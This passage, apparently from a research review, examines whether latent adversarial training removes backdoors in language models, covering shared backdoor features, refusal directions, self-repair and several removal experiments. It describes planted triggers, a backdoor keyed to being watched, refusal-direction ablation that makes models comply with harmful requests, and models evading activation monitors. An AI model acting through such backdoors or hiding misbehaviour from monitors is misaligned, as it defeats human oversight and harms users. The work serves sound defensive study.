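Suppression carried over to all four backdoors to some degree, which is hard to explain if each has a separate mechanism. But the results don't show a single bottleneck. F33881 was the only feature that reduced success by more than 40% in every row, and it barely affected the "watching" backdoor (8%), one of the three sources. None of the five features suppressed the password lock, whose trigger restores normal behavior instead of causing bad behavior. The best feature also varied between backdoors, and a defender without the trigger could not run the test that identifies that feature.

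In a further experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the shared features during the poisoned fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3%, the country backdoor from 89% to 2%, and the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. The effect was sometimes small elsewhere. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning normally relies on these features to plant a backdoor, but it does not test whether an existing backdoor could work without them.

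### Common features and necessary features

A feature is common if it changes under many backdoors. It is necessary for a particular backdoor if removing only that feature stops the behavior. LAT depends on the feature being necessary, because if a trigger can produce the behavior without it, training the model to ignore the feature leaves the trigger working, however many other backdoors involve that feature.

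In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separated the two properties by training sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output of layer 15 perfectly distinguished text with the French trigger from other text. But removing the selected features at that site did not reduce the switch to French, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream at the same layer, removing a selected set of features cut the trigger's success from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to zero for German. These sets were close to necessary, which supports the view, but the researchers used the known triggers to choose the features.

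They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, which is closer to a defender's position. At layer 15, one of the resulting features produced French on 91% of ordinary English prompts, and another produced German on 93%. But passing the activations through these autoencoders, without removing any feature, lowered the triggers' success to 16% for French and to zero for German. The triggers apparently relied on a part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to capture. A latent attack might similarly find a strong route to the behavior but miss the one that the trigger uses.

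Antoun and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared some features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the larger model, and none in the 1-billion-parameter model. They chose these features to detect the triggers, so the overlap is evidence only that the triggers have features in common.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap. Adding F3459 to clean prompts produced the fine-tuned sentiment error 89% of the time, but subtracting it from triggered prompts did not weaken the trigger. They also derived a direction from yes-or-no questions about the model's own safety, as earlier researchers had done to build probes for sleeper agents. Adding this direction produced the sentiment error every time, but subtracting it reduced the trigger's success by only 3.8%. Both directions are sufficient for the behavior without being necessary for the trigger, as the redundancy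 view predicts.

Even the large reductions in the table are weaker evidence of necessity than they look. Removing a feature sets its strength to zero, but subtracting its direction can push an activation well past that point. This may stop a behavior that never used the feature, either by opposing the behavior or by disrupting the model's output in general. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a test of general ability under steering or a comparison with randomly chosen features, either of which would help rule this out.

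Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, provide an example of both effects. Their defense is for LoRA adapters, small trained additions to a frozen base model. It calculates a refusal direction at each layer, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, once for the base model and once with the suspect adapter. While the model runs, the defense changes the activation $h$ at each of the last eight layers to

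$$\hat{h} = h + 1.1\,b + 0.6\,o,$$

where $b$ is the base model's refusal direction and $o$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to $b$, both scaled to length 1.

Across five backdoor attacks, the average success rate fell from 77% to 39% on Llama 3 8B, from 74% to 40% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 78% to 50% on Mistral 7B. Average mathematics accuracy fell only slightly. For adapters trained on commonsense questions, the success rate on Mistral fell much less, from 79% to 71%.

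LoRA-Patch suppresses several backdoors incompletely, using a different pair of directions at each layer rather than one direction throughout. Part of each pair depends on the adapter. Pushing a model toward refusal should also make it refuse more harmful requests, whether or not a backdoor acts through that direction. When Huo and colleagues steered layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3 instead, the success of the two attacks they tried fell to zero, but so did the model's mathematics accuracy, which measuring attack success alone would have missed.

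### Backdoors built in similar ways

The shared features might also be a product of how researchers build test backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues planted all but one of their backdoors by fine-tuning with LoRA, using the same rank and the same choice of weight matrices. LoRA leaves the original weights $W$ frozen and learns a change of the form

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. With their rank of 8, the change to each matrix can alter its output along at most eight directions. An update this limited probably favors connecting to existing machinery over building something new, and full fine-tuning may behave differently.

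The weight-edited backdoor is the exception. It has the same task as the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, but the best feature reduced its success by only 42%, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned one. A classifier trained on the harmful-compliance backdoor to detect triggered prompts also did barely better than chance on the weight-edited one. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the sharing comes from the planting method. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which is to fine-tune a model on harmless data with the same recipe and check whether the same five features change. If those features did change, they would be signs of fine-tuning in general rather than of backdoors.

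The other test sets are narrower. The five attacks on LoRA-Patch all make the model comply with harmful requests, and they combine the same three trigger phrases in different ways. Seven of the eight BEEAR models are versions of Llama 2 7B with the same kind of behavior. Backdoors that produce the same behavior in the same base model are likely to share some mechanisms, at least near the output, so these results are weak evidence about planted behaviors in general. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* assumes only that backdoors with the same task may share mechanisms when it uses the defender's own backdoor as a proxy for an unknown one.

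This narrowness matters less for LAT than it might seem. The attack and the trigger act in the same model and lead to the same behavior, so LAT needs them to work through some of the same features in that model, but those features don't have to recur in other backdoors. In one case, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli subjects, and it then favored Israel in unrelated answers when the prompt contained a date in that year. The five shared features did not reliably suppress this behavior, but two others, specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, did control it. A latent attack on that model might still have found those two features, even though the other backdoors did not share them.

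## Are different activation patterns separate mechanisms or inputs to the same one?

As in the earlier example with fifty directions, LAT is much easier if the many activation patterns behind a behavior all feed into one later mechanism than if each has its own. Most of the evidence on which is true comes from behaviors that nobody planted as a test, mainly writing code and refusing requests.

### Over 800 steering vectors for writing code

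In 2024, an interpretability researcher reported more than 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in code. The search began with one vector, $\theta_0$, which made the model write code when added to the residual stream at layer 8. It came from an earlier method that looks for vectors of a fixed length with a large effect on later activations.

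The researcher then looked for other vectors that had the same effect at a later layer. Let $H(\theta)$ be the model's activations at layer 16, averaged over token positions, when the researcher adds $\theta$ at layer 8. Gradient descent adjusted a new vector $\theta$ to bring $H(\theta)$ close to $H(\theta_0)$ on one prompt. After each step, the procedure removed any part of $\theta$ that lay along $\theta_0$ or along a vector it had already found. Once it finished a vector, it started again with a new one.

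The residual stream of this model has 2,048 dimensions, so the list could hold at most 2,048 vectors. The procedure generated 1,558 before new ones shrank toward zero and stopped having any effect. Up to about the 700th, the vectors gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as $\theta_0$. Failures to produce code became more common toward the 900th, and most vectors after roughly the 1,030th produced none. The vectors that produced code also did so on prompts not used in the search.

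The original vector had a norm of 7, while the others needed a norm of about 20. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code and answered normally. The average of the first 20 vectors also failed to make it write code, but averaging $n$ perpendicular vectors of norm 20 gives a vector of norm $20/\sqrt{n}$, or about 4.5 for 20 vectors. Multiplying the average by $\sqrt{n}$, as a commenter suggested, restored its length and made the model write code.

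### Testing the idea of one shared direction

Perhaps the model has one true direction $d$ for writing code, and all the vectors work because they point slightly toward it. Simple geometry limits how far they can do so. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, each with cosine $c = u_i \cdot d$ to a direction $d$ that also has length 1. The squared components of $d$ along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than the squared length of $d$, so

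$$n c^2 \le 1.$$

With 800 vectors, the cosine $c$ can be at most about 0.035. Even with a cosine this small, a vector of norm 20 has a component of 0.7 along $d$. The original vector, which has norm 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 to have the same component.

Another commenter had at first suggested that the vectors might have cosines of around 0.3 with $d$. A reply proved a general bound that covers vectors that are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose that $m$ vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of at least $\delta$ with $d$, and that the cosine between any two of them is at most $\epsilon$ in size, where $\epsilon$ here is not the norm budget and is smaller than $\delta^2$. Then

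$$m \le \frac{2(1-\delta^2)}{\delta^2-\epsilon} + 1.$$

For $\delta = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this allows at most 23 vectors. The bound can be tighter still. The sum of the vectors has a squared length of at most $m + m(m-1)\epsilon$ and a component along $d$ of at least $m\delta$, and since the squared component can't exceed the squared length,

$$m \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{\delta^2-\epsilon},$$

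which allows only 12 vectors in the same case and gives $n c^2 \le 1$ again when $\epsilon = 0$.

Neither bound depends on the number of dimensions, so hundreds of perpendicular vectors can't all have a large component along one direction, however large the model is. They can all have a small one. The bounds stop applying once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\delta^2$, and the number of vectors can then grow exponentially with the dimension. This matters for LAT because the perturbations from successive searches need not be perpendicular.

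The slight tilt is also a doubtful explanation. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of norm 20 typically has a component of about $20/\sqrt{2048} = 0.44$ along any given direction, positive or negative, so slightly more than 5% of random vectors would reach 0.7 along $d$. If only the component along $d$ mattered, about one random vector in 18 would make the model write code at that norm. This seems unlikely and would be easy to check.

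The failure of the plain average is a more direct problem. Averaging vectors also averages their components along $d$, so if every vector has a component of 0.7, their average does too, even if the average is shorter than the individual vectors. The plain average should therefore have worked as well as a single vector.

The opposite explanation, that each vector triggers the behavior through its own mechanism with its own threshold, fails as well. The rescaled average of $n$ vectors has a component of $20/\sqrt{n}$ along each of them. This is below 7 when $n$ is greater than 8, and single vectors at norm 7 did not produce the behavior.

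A third possibility is that later layers pool the inputs. For example, the model might write code when the sum of squares

$$\sum_i (u_i \cdot z)^2$$

exceeds some threshold, where $z$ is the vector that the researcher adds at layer 8. One vector at norm 20 gives 400, and so does the rescaled average, whereas one vector at norm 7 gives 49 and the plain average of 20 vectors gives 20. The table compares the three explanations.

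| Addition at layer 8 | One shared direction | Separate routes | Pooled inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, norm 20 | code | code | code | code |
| One vector, norm 7 | no code | no code | no code | no code |
| Plain average of 20 vectors | code | no code | no code | no code |
| Average of more than 8, rescaled to norm 20 | code | no code | code | code |

Only pooling fits every row. The sum of squares is just one formula with this property, and four results on a small model can't establish which formula is right. But they are evidence against both a single linear direction and hundreds of unconnected routes.

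### Many patterns at layer 8, one at layer 16

Another commenter looked for where the patterns converge by adding different coding vectors at layer 8 on one harmless prompt and recording the activations at layer 16. Most of the hundreds of vectors led to layer 16 activations that pointed in almost the same direction. The last vectors on the list, which often failed to produce code, gave less similar activations, and randomly chosen vectors gave activations with low similarity to one another.

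As the commenter pointed out, this need not be surprising, because the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly identical outputs. If layers 9 to 16 were linear, averaging the inputs would average their outputs. The plain average would then have produced the same activation at layer 16 as each vector does alone, and the model would have written code.

The convergence is also partly a result of the method, since the search selected vectors that reproduced one activation at layer 16. The result shows that a network can have many early patterns with the same later effect, but not that every way of producing code depends on that activation. Searching for vectors that produce code through a different activation at layer 16 would test that better.

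It is also unclear whether the model ever uses these patterns. The researcher considered that they might be artificial inputs unlike anything that arises from text, which is consistent with their large norms. One could check by having the model write code in response to ordinary requests and measuring whether any of the vectors appear strongly in its activations. If no prompt produces them, it would do no harm if they still worked after LAT, but they would still inflate a count of the patterns that cause a behavior.

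If a planted behavior has this structure, the choice of attack layer matters a great deal. An attack at layer 8 could find one pattern after another, and training could change layers 9 to 16 to ignore only the latest one, leaving hundreds of others. With a norm budget of 10, the attack could reach the original vector but none of those that need a norm of 20, unless it found a shorter combination. An attack at layer 16 would have only one pattern to find. Because the later layers receive the attacked activation directly, training would have to stop them from turning it into the behavior, which would also block every earlier pattern that leads to the layer 16 pattern.

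Attacking later is not always better, though. Jermyn's warning about the last layers still applies, and the French trigger in the Gaperon models shows that a trigger may join the common route very late, in layers that desired behavior also depends on. The best place to attack would be soon after the patterns meet, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell where that is. Attacking several evenly spaced layers, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, is a reasonable hedge if at least one of those layers comes after the patterns meet and before the output becomes too easy to control.

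### Directions that control refusal

Refusal offers a better test than code writing because researchers have removed its directions as well as added them. Like a planted behavior, refusal comes largely from deliberate fine-tuning, and LAT can change how a model represents it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction from the difference between average activations, as LoRA-Patch does, and chose the layer and token position where it worked best. Adding this difference at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing the activations' component along the refusal direction at every layer made them refuse far fewer harmful requests. The direction was therefore sufficient for refusal and, in these tests, close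 to necessary.

Finding one such direction does not exclude others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more by gradient descent in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They required that adding a direction induce refusal, with more of it making refusal more likely, and that deleting the direction stop refusal without changing answers to harmless prompts. The team then extended the search from single directions to what they call concept cones. With perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, a cone is the set

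$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

without the zero vector, in which every direction should have the same effects on refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Effectiveness varied within the cones, since some of the 256 directions they sampled from each one worked much less well than others, especially in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension.

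A cone could still surround a single direction $d$. By the earlier bound, five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of up to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $d$. If all five reach that maximum, every direction in their cone has a cosine with $d$ at least that large, so adding any of these directions would push the activation toward $d$. The results from deleting directions are harder to explain this way. If an activation lies entirely along $d$, deleting its component along one of the five vectors, $b_i$, removes only one fifth of its component along $d$. That might not stop refusal unless the model was close to a threshold or later layers amplified the change.

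Wollschläger and colleagues then tested whether perpendicular directions act independently. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference between averages and deleted each of the two in turn. Deleting either one weakened the other in later layers, so the model's computation had connected them. This fits the finding that perpendicular coding vectors at layer 8 converge by layer 16.

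The team therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if deleting one does not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer $l$ in a chosen set:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big).$$

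Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation at layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation when the researchers delete $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. They added a penalty to the search for violating these equations, so the independence is approximate.

A search under this penalty for directions independent of all the earlier ones still found several that affected refusal. Their effects were well above those of random vectors, but directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together reduced refusal further, and deleting four or more reduced it more than deleting the difference between averages. Deleting several differences taken from different layers gave no such improvement. Some prompts also changed how strongly the first independent direction appeared, so input text can affect at least that one.

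Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms. For LAT, that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Let $p$ and $q$ be the strengths of two independent directions, and suppose that a later layer makes the model refuse whenever

$$p + q > 3.$$

Deleting $p$ has no effect on $q$, so the directions pass the test. Over many prompts, deleting both stops more refusals than deleting either one, so their effects also accumulate. But both directions act through the same sum, so a single weight update that weakened the link from this sum to the output would disable both. The test measures whether two directions affect each other, but the outcome of LAT depends on whether they use the same weights to produce the behavior.

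The search method may also have made this kind of shared endpoint more likely. The team trained every direction on the same target responses, which it generated by adding or deleting the original difference between averages. The team acknowledges that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### A shared core with separate parts

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests a model cannot carry out. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. They differed mainly in the wording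 they produced, with some leading to moral objections and others to statements that the question was unclear. The patterns were similar in Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model, although the figures at the steering strengths the paper highlights are mostly close to 100%, which makes differences hard to see.

Deleting the directions revealed clearer differences between them. The table gives the percentage of originally refused prompts that each model no longer refused after the deletion, first for directions from single categories and then for one calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories.

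| Deleted direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A simple model shows why mixing could help so much. Suppose that each category's direction is

$$r_i = \frac{s + t_i}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $s$ is a part that all categories share, $t_i$ is specific to one category, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between any two directions is then 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Deleting a single $r_i$ removes half of an activation that lies along $s$. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared part and mostly cancels the specific ones, so deleting the average removes 11/12 of it, or about 92%.

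The real directions are less regular than this. Joad and colleagues write that deleting the general safety direction made refusal collapse on safety-related prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its effect of only 1.8% on Gemma in the pooled test. Still, sparse autoencoders supported the idea of a shared core, because a small set of features recurred across categories, while a longer list appeared in only one or a few. The team measured these features at the token just before the response, so patterns that differed earlier could have converged by then.

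The results suggest that different activation patterns share some mechanisms but not others, which falls between the two main views. Training against a single kind of bad response might therefore remove one form of a broader behavior and leave the others.

### Self-repair after a removal

Deleting a direction or component can mislead because other parts of the network may compensate, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from another prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct word. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduced the score of the most likely word, also reduced it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored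 about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, which randomly disables components during training, could not explain this because the model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where the logit is the model's score for the correct next token and DE, the direct effect, is the part of the score that comes straight from the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the original contribution. Perhaps 30% came from the normalization step before the output, which divides by the length of the residual stream. Removing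 a head usually shortens the stream, so the step enlarges whatever remains.

A network has several directions for a behavior if different activations can each cause that behavior while the network is intact. Self-repair is a change in the network's response after someone removes a component that was in use. A network can have either one without the other. For example, suppose that one component contributes $x$ to the output and a later one always responds by contributing $-0.7x$. The output is $0.3x$, so removing the first component lowers it by only $0.3x$ rather than $x$. This looks like 70% self-repair, but the network has no second route to the behavior. The later component's contribution has dropped to zero because the first component's signal is gone.

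Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what usually happens. They had four chat models judge statements as true or false, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main internal signal instead of simply removing it. The normal signal corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, a neutral midpoint to 0, and the signal for the opposite answer to $-1$. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should show a sudden rise in its contribution $E_r$. Most of the components they measured followed a straight line instead:

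$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened.

This is good evidence that existing opposition accounts for much apparent self-repair, but it does not rule out real backups. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so they could have missed other kinds of backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in a 410-million-parameter model. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, the net response of backup heads grew while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar redundancy in refusal,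 where some features stayed inactive until the team suppressed earlier ones.

Dormant backups are also hard to find in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) contains a proof that measuring components one by one in an intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that has nothing to do with the behavior. The method it proposes is to remove the main components first and then look for others whose removal now matters more. This also complicates the earlier tests of necessary features, because a behavior can survive the removal of a feature that normally causes it. (Interventions on selected directions can mislead in the other way too, by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.)

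Existing opposition is a minor problem for LAT. It can make the behavior weaken more slowly than the signal behind it, but the training loss depends on the final output, so it still penalizes whatever behavior remains. A backup that switches on during a latent attack is also a minor problem, because it keeps the loss high and gradient descent will act on it too. A backup that needs information from the trigger itself is more dangerous. LAT's prompts do not contain the trigger, so when training disables the main route, this backup stays inactive and adds nothing to the loss. It could then take over the first time the real trigger appears.

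## Does suppressing the patterns an adversary finds suppress the others?

Researchers can test whether a backup like this survives by training a backdoored model with LAT on prompts without the trigger, then adding the trigger to the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with five models.

### Five backdoors planted through human feedback

Rando and colleagues had built the models for a competition in finding backdoors. They planted the backdoors during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people prefer. The models normally gave helpful and harmless answers, but they complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger.

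Sheshadri and colleagues assumed a defender who does not know the trigger and has only a rough idea of the bad behavior. They therefore took their bad examples from the harmful responses in a public preference dataset, not from the triggered models' output. They fine-tuned each model using direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without LAT. A reward model from the competition then scored the responses, with safer ones scoring higher. The table gives average rewards for four of the triggers.

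| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone helped somewhat with three of these triggers and hardly at all with "ILoveAppleJuice". DPO also entrenched the fifth backdoor, "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT made triggered responses much safer in every row, and it lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge benchmark by less than one percentage point relative to DPO.

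The last two columns show that removal was incomplete, since the trigger still made responses less safe. Let $G$ be the average reward without the trigger minus the average reward with it. The share of this gap that training closes is

$$1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{before}}}.$$

LAT shrank the gap for the string of digits and symbols from 15.1 to 1.7, a reduction of 89%. It closed 87% of the gap for both "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", but only 50% for "ILoveAppleJuice", where the reward after LAT was 3.947 without the trigger and 0.001 with it.

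An average near zero could mean that every triggered response became somewhat unsafe, or that some stayed as harmful as before while others became safe. In the second case, if $p$ is the share of harmful responses,

$$-4.59\,p + 3.95\,(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.46$. The trigger would then still work on almost half the prompts. The average reward cannot distinguish between these cases.

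Sheshadri and colleagues also ran both methods with training prompts that included guessed triggers, which a team in the competition had reconstructed. LAT then closed 93% to 98% of the gap for three of the triggers in the table, and 58% for "ILoveAppleJuice". With the guesses, the triggered reward for "CalatheaOrnata" was 2.43 under LAT and −12.74 under DPO. The improvement from adding the guesses suggests that LAT without them had left some of the trigger's patterns in place.

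Even without the guesses, LAT greatly weakened four triggers that were absent from its training prompts. This may be because the attack found activations close to those the triggers produce, or because it found quite different ones and the effect of training on them spread to the triggers' activations. Telling which happened would require comparing the attack's activations with the triggers', and Sheshadri and colleagues report no such comparison.

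LAT may also have made the models better at resisting harmful requests in general, without doing anything specific to the backdoor. In the team's experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), combining LAT with refusal training and perturbations of the input embeddings protected models against attacks they had not been trained on. On Llama 3 8B, one automated attack succeeded 3.3% of the time against the combination and 14.3% against refusal training alone. But the team still found prompts that made the model comply. Bailey and colleagues also found that LAT-trained models could still misbehave while monitors scored their activations as harmless.

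Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviors.

### How quickly removed knowledge returns

If a model quickly relearns something it was trained to forget, the training probably left much of the underlying mechanism intact. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on Zephyr 7B, which they had trained to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They used two unlearning methods, each with and without LAT. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text it should forget, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for such text toward a random vector.

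The team then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two examples of the unlearned material and recorded its best score on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models without LAT regained 74.7% of the points they had lost to unlearning, and the models with LAT regained 59.9%. Two examples can't teach a whole subject, so most of the regained knowledge must have remained in the weights, with or without LAT.

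LAT's advantage comes partly from how the team calculated these percentages. With RMU, retraining raised the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 35.0% without LAT and from 24.4% to 31.0% with it. Both models gained 6.6 points, but the LAT model started lower, so this gain was 35% of its gap, compared with 45% for the model without LAT. With gradient ascent on biology, the LAT model regained more points than the model without LAT (28.5 against 25.6) but still finished lower (55.4% against 63.0%). In these cases, LAT suppressed the knowledge more strongly at first but did not slow its return.

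Relearning is only indirect evidence about backdoors. LAT can remove a planted behavior by breaking the link between the trigger and an ability, and the ability itself should usually remain. A more direct test would be to retrain a repaired model on a few triggered examples and measure how fast the link returns. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report this test for the five backdoored models.

### Removing one backdoor by training on another

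Better evidence that suppression can spread comes from models with several backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the models had eight backdoors, each triggered by its own three unusual words. Depending on the backdoor, the model would switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, write in upper or lower case, or output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

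The team removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the backdoor's trigger but kept the normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then tested all the other triggers. A control model trained on similar text without any triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting could not explain the loss of a backdoor.

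On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. On the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either of the two language backdoors inserted during pretraining also removed the other. Removing the language backdoors also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which was added in a later training stage, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language ones.

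The two fixed sentences were the main exception. On Llama 3.1 8B, their triggers still worked almost every time after the team removed other kinds of backdoors, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

The product of gradients from the earlier calculation is the same whichever of the two patterns training suppresses, so it can't explain this one-sidedness by itself. A difference in margins might explain it. Suppose a fixed sentence is far more likely than any other continuation, while French is only slightly more likely than English. An equal drop in log-probability could then stop the French but not the fixed sentence. The team always took the model's most likely next token, so the success rate would not show this partial weakening.

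To explain when removal spreads, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different training runs caused inside the model. For each attention head and feed-forward block $\ell$, they calculated the average cosine distance $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ between its activations before and after a run, using text that contained the trigger for backdoor $b$. They then compared a run that removed another backdoor, $b'$, with the run that removed $b$ itself:

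$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\,\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\,\right|.$$

When the cross activation shift distance (CASD) was small, the trigger for $b$ had usually stopped working. The rank correlation between CASD and the trigger's remaining success rate was above 0.9 in the larger Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The success rate typically stayed high until CASD fell below some value, then dropped sharply.

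This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. If a run stops the French trigger from working for any reason, the model goes back to continuing the text in English, just as it does after the run that targets French. Many activations will change by similar amounts in both runs because the output changed in the same way. CASD also ignores the direction of a change, so two runs that rotate an activation by the same angle in opposite directions count as identical.

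A larger problem for applying the result to LAT is that the triggers are similar. French and capital letters have little in common as outputs, so the part the backdoors share may be the model's response to any strange three-word phrase. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that removing a backdoor might partly teach the model to ignore such phrases. In one check, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of this pair.

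LAT's suppression cannot spread in this way when its prompts contain no trigger-like phrases. Bouger and colleagues show that a short training run can suppress backdoors whose triggers never appear in its data, but this may happen through a different mechanism from the one LAT needs.

### Making backdoors converge

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, developed a defense that brings different backdoors together before removing them. The defender plants two new backdoors in a suspect model, both of which produce the harmless response "What can I say". The defender then trains the model to respond normally to those two triggers, without using the attacker's trigger.

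The main tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model classified the sentiment of short texts and began its answer with "Aha" when the input contained the attacker's trigger, which was a single word, a phrase or a paragraph. On average, the triggers worked between 95% and 99% of the time before the defense and between 3% and 6% afterward. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the success rate at 41% for Mistral and about 90% for the other two models. The defense also worked on two of the RLHF backdoors from the LAT experiment, including "CalatheaOrnata". The results are not directly comparable with LAT's, because Lin and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, while the LAT experiment used average rewards.

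The defense works by planting new backdoors that change what the attacker's trigger does, so that it also tends to produce "What can I say". In one Qwen model, the layers that mattered most for the attacker's trigger moved from around layer 18 to around layer 4, where the new backdoors operated. Disabling a single attention head in the critical layers reduced the trigger's success by 40% on average before the planting and by 94% afterward. The trigger had apparently come to depend on the same route as the new backdoors, so closing that route stopped it.

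This is evidence that a defender can create a bottleneck, but not that planted behaviors already have one. Lin and colleagues plotted the activations and found that the old and new triggers formed one cluster at the final layer but followed different paths through the middle layers. Triggers that produce the same response should have similar activations at the final layer, because that layer determines the next word. The takeover was also incomplete until the team added a loss that pulled the two new backdoors' final activations together.

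LAT plants no new backdoor and has no comparable step to draw a trigger's separate route toward a common one.

### Other triggers that survive in image classifiers

Bouger, Lin and their colleagues tested whether particular triggers stopped working, while Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for other triggers that still worked after a defense had suppressed the original. They studied two small image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, not language models. The backdoors made the classifiers assign any image with the trigger to one fixed class.

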